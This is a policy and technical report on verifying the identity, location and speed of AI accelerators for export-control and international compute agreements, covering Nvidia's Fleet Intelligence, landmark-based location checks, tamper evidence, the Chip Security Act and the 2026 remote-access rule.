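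Rajaraman and colleagues would put the 5G radio inside the GPU's package, so that replies bypass the operator's server. No such GPU exists, the simulation covered one device in an otherwise idle cell, and the design assumes that nobody can tamper with the package. Their rule for late replies would still be useful with any connection. They set the time limit so that an honest accelerator replies late once in 1,000 challenges. If the auditor challenges 20,000 honest accelerators at once, about 20 will reply late. The auditor should therefore flag an accelerator only after it misses the limit at least nine times in 1,000 challenges. An honest accelerator would do that in about one in a million such series, if its misses are independent.

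Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a GPU finish competing for the same counter. Before the sale, somebody runs a test program on each GPU with many starting numbers, called seeds, and records the results. Later, the landmark sends one of those seeds and compares the GPU's answer with the record. Each seed gives a different answer, so replaying an old answer doesn't work.

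In a test of 24 H200s, one run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The test does not come close to showing that the method can distinguish 20,000 GPUs, or that a fingerprint survives years of use. The run time is an even bigger problem for checking location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, which could hide an extra 2,900 kilometres of distance. A fingerprint is also a permanent identifier, so whoever holds the records can recognise the GPU in every audit.

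Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. It remained stable during six hours at full load and distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. But those are different products, and an auditor needs to tell apart thousands of GPUs of the same model.

### What a location service can and cannot do

Chip location verification is close to practical use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that it would take 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that existing servers could keep the cost down. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reports that fewer than 500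 landmarks would be enough for good accuracy worldwide.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, while Scher and Thiergart describe its precision as relatively low. Both can be right, since an export rule may require the auditor to know only which country the chip is in. The method gives no information while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert shipments.

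An operator may also want to hide its sites from the landmarks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests having the chip contact the landmarks and time their replies itself, without necessarily giving its identity. The chip could then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing its position. This extra privacy would require the auditor to put more trust in the chip's firmware to measure and calculate correctly.

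### When one company does everything

Nvidia certifies its GPUs' keys, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the company's location software measures delays to Nvidia's own servers, so Nvidia also operates the landmarks.

A maker could help an operator hide fast chips, either by choice or under a secret court order. It could write firmware that reports a lower speed, sign the firmware, and add its hash to the accepted list. The maker's verification service would then pass the chips, and so would an independent verifier, because it would use the same list. The maker could also make a rival's chips fail verification even though they report accurately.

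After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said they contain no kill switches or back doors. This may well be true, but attestation can't confirm it for a customer in China, because Nvidia decides which firmware counts as genuine. The table compares five remedies.

| Remedy | What it could expose or prevent | What it would miss | State of the remedy for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
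| Independent verifier | False results from the maker's service | False certificates and reference values | Available for Nvidia GPUs, using Nvidia's data |
| Reference values in a public log | A secret list for one operator | Bad firmware that everyone receives | Nvidia publishes values; the log would be new |
| Open design | Flaws and back doors in the design | A chip that differs from the design | Open designs exist for small security chips |
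| Second root of trust | A lie by one of two chips | A lie that both chips accept | Many servers have a TPM, but it doesn't check the accelerator |
| Joint key ceremony | Certificates or firmware approved by one party alone | Keys extracted from finished chips | Proposed |

The maker should be able to add entries to the log but not change or remove them, and anyone should be able to read it. If the maker approved special firmware for one customer, the firmware's hash would appear in the log, and an auditor could ask why only one operator uses that version.

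In a joint key ceremony, several parties create a signing key together. With five parties, each could generate a share on its own computer, and the chip's permanent memory would hold the matching public key. Signing new firmware would require any three of the five, and nobody would ever hold the whole key. Neither the maker nor its government could then sign firmware alone. The drawback is slower updates. If three parties took a month to agree on an urgent security update, the operator's accelerators would remain vulnerable for that month.

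For an ordinary domestic audit, an independent verifier, a public log and laboratory tests of a few chips bought at random would probably be enough. These cost little and require no new accelerators. A foreign government that suspects the maker itself would also want a say in which firmware the maker signs, and some evidence that the factory built the published design.

### States that distrust each other's chips

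Suppose the 20,000 accelerators are American and the operator is in China, or the accelerators are Chinese and the inspectors are American. In either case, the maker is under the authority of one side's government, so the other side has good reason to doubt everything the maker signs. Three proposals address this problem.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each accelerator, inside a secure enclosure. In the strongest design, the processor sits on the accelerator's data path, for example in place of the network card, so it can check what goes in and out without relying on the accelerator's own reports.

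Both states would still have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open to outside inspection, and its rules to change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve. Checking that the finished chip matches the design is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists one way to do this, comparing a scan of the chip's layout with its published design, as an unsolved research problem.

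It would also take a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the transition would end between early 2029 and early 2033. Adding the hardware to existing accelerators would be faster, but a cheat might find it easier to separate from the chip. Firmware changes would be faster still, but would rely on the limited protection that accelerators already have.

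#### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, avoids depending on any one device. It proposes six separate sources of evidence:

1. security features built into the accelerators;
2. network taps, which record data passing between accelerators;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
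5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

A complete version of any layer is supposed to verify compliance on its own. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and these chances were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. In practice the chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a state that can replace chips can also threaten whistleblowers and tell its staff what to say in interviews.

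The human layers need little new technology and could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The taps and sensors could be added to existing accelerators, but both sides would have to vet them, so the problem of trusting hardware would partly remain.

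#### A design without mutually trusted chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, tries to remove that problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, hosts the draft. Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up on building processors that rival states can both trust. Arms-control researchers have tried to build such electronics for nuclear inspections for three decades, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

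In his design, each side trusts only its own computers:

1. The inspectors install a tap that hashes the network traffic entering and leaving the operator's AI servers. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. A glass fibre splitter copies the tap's output to the operator, which calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the tap tried to send out anything else, the operator would see it.
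3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside its data centre.
4. In that room, each side's computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the AI work.
5. If the computers agree, the room releases a short result. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the two sides investigate.

The only parts that both sides must trust are simple ones, such as the splitter and one-way links, which contain no computer logic. Either side could examine one in a laboratory.

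The design depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps. Inspectors would learn nothing from the taps about an undeclared data centre. At a declared one, they would learn what work the servers did, but not who made the accelerators or which firmware they run, which is what chip attestation is meant to establish. To check compliance with a rule about TPP or origin, they would still need certificates and physical tests.

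| | Flexible guarantees | Six layers | Low-trust design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Depends on the layer; vetted taps and sensors for two of them | Simple optical parts and physical security |
| Works with existing accelerators | Some versions | Most layers | Yes, by design |
| Main unsolved problem | Checking that the chip matches its design | Making the technical layers hard to evade | Building and testing the whole system |

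The low-trust design requires the least trust of the three, but it is also the least developed. Cankaya leaves several basic questions to outside experts, including how large an evasion would have to be to matter.

### How capable an opponent to plan for

Ansari warns against simply calling a chip "tamper-proof", because how well it resists tampering depends on the attacker. He divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial companies will mostly look for weak firmware checks or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups outside government may physically attack selected chips. States can do the same in specialist laboratories, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they would attack thousands of chips one by one. He thinks they are more likely to compromise the supply chain, so that every chip leaves the factory with the same hidden weakness.

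He also rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones most relevant to proving what a chip is.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Attestation with today's commercial protections | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state in possession of the chip | Requires research and development |
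| Claims from flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, not a panel's. His rating for ordinary commercial attestation already looks out of date. It now belongs in the top category, because Fleet Intelligence, which attests Blackwell GPUs for their operators, became generally available a month after his paper. The gap between ordinary commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a hostile state is still as wide as he describes.

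### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari concludes that safeguards should be matched to who might cheat, rather than aim for perfect resistance to tampering. For companies and non-state groups, it is enough to make cheating more expensive than complying. For states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as seals show nuclear inspectors whether equipment has been opened.

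The arithmetic supports him when an operator has to attack many chips, because inspectors can make up for imperfect seals by checking more of them. Suppose the operator tampers with 200 of its 20,000 accelerators, and inspectors recognise the signs only half the time. With 299 random checks, they would have a 78% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Doubling the checks to about 600 would raise the chance to 95%.

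Whether a 78% chance of detection deters cheating depends on how the penalty compares with the gain. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At 78%, the penalty has to be more than about 1.28 times the gain. A cloud company that could lose its supply of chips would probably be deterred. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might not be, especially if it could finish training a model before the next inspection.

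Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction. They consider an enclosure that reveals tampering sufficient for verifying what an accelerator has done. For a promise about what it will do, they want the enclosure to permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules, because a party that no longer cares about being caught could break the seal.

Ansari's standard also does little against the threat he considers most serious for states, a weakness that the factory builds into every chip. The seals would be intact because nobody tampered with the chips afterward, and the inspector's comparison chip would have the same weakness. Finding it would take an independent check of the design and the factory, or a system such as Cankaya's that doesn't require trusting the chip.

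A more immediate obstacle is that today's accelerators weren't built to show tampering. Ansari notes that the H100's security features were designed for sharing machines between cloud customers and do not protect the GPU from physical attack. Before inspectors could rely on evidence of tampering, somebody would have to fit seals or enclosures, photograph them, and record every authorised repair.

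Even then, a broken seal wouldn't show who broke it or why. If accidents damaged one in 1,000 of the operator's 20,000 seals each year, 20 would break without any cheating. Treating each as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheat tamper with 20 seals a year without consequences. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the normal rate of false alarms before the system goes into use, and to agree in advance on how far an investigation may go and how it must end.

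## Getting chip makers and operators to take part

Seals, landmarks, public logs and signed evidence work only if companies agree to them. A maker has to certify each chip, publish reference values and let outsiders check its claims. An operator has to let inspectors in and let its accelerators answer challenges. Some companies will do this only if they would lose chips, customers or an export licence by refusing.

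### What each party gains and loses

| Party | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Access to export markets; evidence that its chips stayed where it sold them | Development costs; liability for what the data shows; buyers who suspect a back door |
| Operator | Better supply of chips; perhaps faster approval and fewer inspections | Secrecy about customers and capacity; staff time; some speed on older chips |
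| Exporting government | Leads on diverted chips without visiting every site | The cost of checking; foreign buyers who switch to another country's chips |
| Host government | A continued supply of chips for its data centres | Some control over foreign inspections on its territory |
| Rival maker | Buyers who don't want tracked chips | Sales, if a law requires proofs that its chips can't give |

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, show why a maker might want better evidence. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia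 Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with reported links to a former Megaspeed executive. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts that the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed it had originally shipped those servers to a customer in Malaysia. Outsiders have only Nvidia's word for its count, whereas signed answers to an independent auditor's challenges would have given Nvidia evidence to show Congress.

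The same evidence could also create legal trouble for a maker. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If daily checks showed that 2,000 of a customer's 20,000 GPUs had stopped responding, Nvidia could hardly claim ignorance when that customer ordered more. A maker that didn't collect such data could claim ignorance more easily.

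Recent and proposed rules make it riskier for suppliers not to know how their chips are used. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chip makers to report credible information about diversion.

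An operator would most like faster approval in return, but US rules don't promise it. Since November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to National Law Review, officials consider the effect on US national security, the strength of the destination country's export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement. If the operator in the example were a Malaysian company, officials might still decide mainly on Malaysia's record, even if all 20,000 accelerators passed attestation.

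The operator may also have more to fear from the chip maker than from the auditor. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on how busy each GPU is, which an auditor enforcing a speed limit has no use for. Nvidia might use that data when negotiating the operator's next order, and it also supplies the operator's competitors.

A company that only rents out space and power has a different reason to want attestation. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) warns that US export controls follow the hardware indefinitely, so a host may be liable for its tenants' GPUs. Attestation would let the host check which chips are in its building without looking at the tenants' work.

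Location signals from chips appeal to the US government because its export bureau has far too few people to visit every site. They would be useful even if they didn't stop every smuggler. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, believes even a rough signal would help officials decide which chips to investigate.

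Host governments are under pressure too. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The minister has also urged Nvidia to be more open about its corporate customers. An operator in Malaysia may therefore have to give two governments overlapping but different information.

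A buyer who objects to Nvidia's tracking requirement could look for a maker without one, so Nvidia could lose sales by acting alone. A law covering every advanced chip would remove its rivals' advantage and might shut out makers whose accelerators don't support attestation. Nvidia could then have a commercial reason to support strict technical requirements, especially if they resembled its own product. A law that specifies what an auditor must be able to verify, without naming a method, would leave more room for competitors.

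### How Fleet Intelligence became a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in" software that customers would install themselves. It said the software could read data but not change a GPU's settings. That same month, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location, which would also be an optional update. The service became generally available in May 2026.

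By November, participation was no longer entirely voluntary. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so the status is valuable when chips are scarce. Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool lets these customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

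In about a year, Nvidia had turned an optional service into a condition of doing business, without any law requiring it. This suggests that a dominant maker can bring operators into a verification scheme faster than a legislature can. But a company can drop its own requirement when political attention moves elsewhere. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gave neither a start date nor a precise method for checking location in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

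The requirement also covers only some of the likely smuggling routes. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports GPUs legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. Such a company may never install the GPUs, let alone Nvidia's software. Nvidia could still catch some of these cases by comparing the GPUs it shipped with those its customers enrolled, and asking about any that were still not enrolled after, say, 90 days.

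Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock, mentioned earlier, is 20.2 million accelerators.

100,000 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.5%

This comparison is rough because the two counts differ in scope. Epoch AI's count includes accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which can't join Nvidia's service. Nvidia counts the GPUs using its service anywhere, not the GPUs owned by the foreign neoclouds that must now use it. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that without the number of GPUs subject to the requirement, nobody can calculate what share of them the service covers. Some of the 100,000 may also be Hopper GPUs, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest.

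### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn part of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

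*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department would choose among options that include location signals and periodic on-site audits.

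Much therefore depends on how the department applies the Act, since it could satisfy the text with inspections alone and no cryptography. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections aren't necessarily random, and an operator that knows the date can prepare. The year is also a long wait for a measure that Nvidia already requires of some customers, and the original bill allowed 180 days.

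The text leaves more room for an operator's privacy than the talk of "tracking" suggests, because its question, whether a chip has been diverted to certain destinations, has a yes-or-no answer. The department could accept proof that all 20,000 accelerators are in permitted countries without asking for serial numbers or street addresses, but it could also demand a full inventory.

#### Whether tracking is feasible

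The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, a Democrat who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, gives a different account of the company's view. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could do what the bill requires but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

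Foster supports the bill and is describing private conversations, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's later actions support it. Nvidia requires customers to prove the identity and location of their GPUs, so it can't easily maintain that nobody can do this. The word "untested" is easier to defend, because published tests of location by signal delay have involved few GPUs, and no test has shown that Fleet Intelligence would catch an operator determined to cheat.

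Cost doesn't support the objection. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, compared the options in September 2026 and found that location signals were the cheapest, according to Infobae's account of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The magazine itself describes them as the hardest option to evade. It makes sense that signals cost less than visits, since the keys are already in the chips and a server can challenge thousands of chips a day. The ranking might change for older accelerators that need new firmware or can attest only in a slower mode.

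#### The hearings of December 2026

Three days of hearings at the start of December gave the bill new momentum. On 1 December, Huang spent hours in a closed session with two House committees. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs one of them, complained afterwards that Huang most often answered that he didn't recall or didn't know. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports Mast's view that Nvidia's controls had probably suited a maker of video-game chips but not a company so important to national security.

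At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, and blamed a supply chain in which chips pass to a customer's customer's customer. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that Teter had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections. A seller's right to inspect has little effect unless customers face a consequence for refusing.

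The hearings ended without a finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Shortly before the Senate hearing began, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott's was the last approval needed from congressional leaders and that the bills had changed little. In early December 2026 the defence bill still had to pass, and the White House could still press for changes, but the Act's chances were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

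In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to strip the defence bill of a measure that would have given US buyers priority for AI chips. A year later it presented its own tracking requirement to Congress as evidence of good faith. It may have concluded that it couldn't stop a law this time and would do better to influence what the law requires.

### China's objections

Chinese buyers may see a chip that proves its identity to an American server as a threat. China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could let the United States into secure systems. Nvidia denies this, and it said when it announced its monitoring service that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

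Answering a location challenge doesn't require any of these. It gives the server no access to a customer's data and no control over the chip, so the objection that it might switch off the chip is mistaken. The worry that a chip might contain one of these features anyway is harder to dismiss because, as noted earlier, attestation can't confirm Nvidia's denial.

Future laws could give buyers more reason to worry about kill switches. The Chip Security Act would help officials locate chips but not disable them. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A foreign owner would find it hard to tell such a chip from one with a kill switch. Once buyers linked attestation with licensing, it would be much harder to persuade them that attestation is harmless.

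The cost to Nvidia in China may be limited. It has already told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026. Sales elsewhere matter more, and Transformer describes an argument against the bill that foreign governments may distrust tracked American chips and turn to Chinese makers such as Huawei. The magazine judged, however, that Huawei was still far behind on quality and scale. Tang and Tran similarly warn that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own chips.

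An operator in Malaysia or Brazil might agree to prove that its chips are in the country, yet refuse to send a foreign company daily data on how it uses them. This is a strong argument against collecting more than a rule needs. The press would call both "chip tracking", and a government that wants only proof of location should take care not to require usage data as well.

### A known chip with an unknown user

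Even if the US government knew the identity and location of every chip, it wouldn't know who was using them. From the early 2020s, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators could rent time on them remotely in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

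The remote-access rule of November 2026 is aimed at this trade. Take an operator in Malaysia that rents 700 of its H100s to a company with headquarters in China:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP

That is under the limit of 12 million, so this part of the rule doesn't require a licence. The operator then rents 100 more to a reseller in Singapore, which passes them on to the same Chinese company:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

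The operator now needs a licence because the rule counts access through intermediaries. The accelerators are unchanged, in the same racks with the same firmware, and an auditor who challenged them before and after would get equally valid answers.

The purpose of the computing can matter as much as who the customer is. The rule exempts computing used exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the company files a notice. If the Chinese customer switched all 800 GPUs from recommending shoes to training a chatbot, the operator would lose the exemption. The rule also covers customers elsewhere that train or supply models for companies in restricted countries, so an auditor might have to find out who the model is for as well as check the rental contract.

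Suppliers have to ask about all this, and when a shipment needs no licence, they must warn the recipient that later changes in use could require one. Data centres that were already over the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence. Nvidia has reportedly gone further and told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China, a percentage that an accelerator can't verify either.

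Customers can also divide their work. Tang and Tran report that if someone could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. A tenth of the current limit is 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s. Many more universities and ordinary businesses would then have to prove who they are, and cloud companies might have to compare the accounts, payments and working patterns of many honest customers to catch one evasive one.

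The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller doesn't ship the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it the power to regulate these rentals. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited them. Nvidia says it is applying the new rule worldwide and supports a law to authorise it. A court or a later administration could still leave auditors without a clear right to demand customer records.

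### Who could pay, and what the law could require

The direct costs of attestation are small compared with the price of the GPUs, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Researchers at IAPS estimated that the firmware update for location checks might cost under $1 million, in addition to the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks mentioned earlier. At the upper figure, landmarks would cost $125 a year per GPU if spread across 100,000 GPUs, or $12.50 across a million.

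The operator's indirect costs could be much larger. If its 20,000 accelerators were an older model that could attest only in a mode that slowed them by 5%, the operator would lose the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators. A sensible law would require new chips to attest during ordinary use and let operators of older chips choose inspections instead.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free of charge, so Nvidia currently bears the software's cost. This suits small cloud companies, but it gives Nvidia the data. An independent verifier needs another source of income. A verifier hired and paid directly by the operator would have a reason not to upset its client. A levy on exported chips could avoid this problem. At $20 per chip, a million chips would raise $20 million, which the regulator could use to run landmarks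 and assign verifiers to operators.

Lenders might also give operators a reason to take part. A bank whose loan is secured on 20,000 accelerators wants to know that they are still there, and might offer better terms to an operator that can prove it. This is only a possibility, but unlike most arguments for attestation, it doesn't depend on export policy.

A law that wanted evidence without full disclosure could divide the duties like this:

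- makers certify each chip's key and speed class, and publish reference values that any verifier can use;
- exporters write the duty to attest into their sales contracts and pass it on to later buyers;
- operators answer challenges, explain missing chips within a set time and admit inspectors at short notice;
- regulators accept a yes-or-no proof wherever their rule needs only a yes or no.

The last duty may be the hardest to secure, because officials are used to receiving names and quantities. The new rule requires both. When a US-owned company receives chips in one of the five higher-risk countries without a licence, a monthly report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name, its TPP, the quantity and the date. As long as regulators also collect these reports, a cryptographic proof adds to the operator's work without protecting its secrets.

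### Terms that limit what an auditor learns

Where cryptography can't hide a fact, a contract or regulation can still restrict what people do with it. Tang and Tran suggest that monitoring of cloud customers may need clear limits on what data people collect, how long they keep it, who sees it and what they may use it for. The table applies similar limits to an audit of accelerators, using illustrative figures.

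| Subject | Possible term | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The auditor may use evidence only to enforce the rule named in the agreement | Another agency may have legal power to demand the evidence |
| Collection | The verifier takes identity, firmware and speed class, but not utilisation or temperature | The operator's software may send more than the agreement allows |
| Access | Only named staff may see identifiers, and the operator can read the access log | An authorised employee may leak them |
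| Retention | The verifier deletes identifiers after 90 days unless a chip has failed or there is a dispute | Somebody may have kept a copy |
| Verifier | An independent body checks the evidence and tells the auditor only the agreed result | It still depends on the maker for reference values |
| Inspections | Operators that attest receive fewer routine visits | A cheat may attest in order to avoid inspectors |

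Limits on what audit data can be used for should bind the chip maker as well as the auditor. Otherwise Nvidia could use data it collected for an export audit to target its sales calls. The operator should also ask to be notified, where the law allows, of any outside demand for its evidence so that it can object.

If the verifier keeps files only briefly, the operator is better protected, but past results are harder to recheck. To meet both aims, the verifier can keep only a salted hash of each file while the operator keeps the file itself. If a flaw or dispute arises later, the operator supplies the original, and the verifier uses the hash to check whether it has changed. An operator that has lost the file would have to accept a new inspection.

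Fewer inspections are probably the most valuable thing a regulator can offer in return. Suppose inspectors normally visit four times a year and check 299 accelerators each time, or 1,196 in all. An operator that attests every day could receive one visit instead. That visit would still have a 95% chance of finding a fraud involving 1% of the fleet, and the operator's staff would handle 897 fewer checks a year.

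The date has to remain unpredictable. A regulator might give each attesting operator a one-in-four chance of a visit every quarter, which averages one a year, but the chance of no visit in a given year would be:

0.75<sup>4</sup> ≈ 32%

Nearly a third of operators would go a year without an inspection. It would be safer to guarantee each operator one visit a year on a random date and add a small chance of another, so that it can't assume the first visit is the last. An operator that stopped attesting, or couldn't explain its missing chips, would go back to four visits a year.
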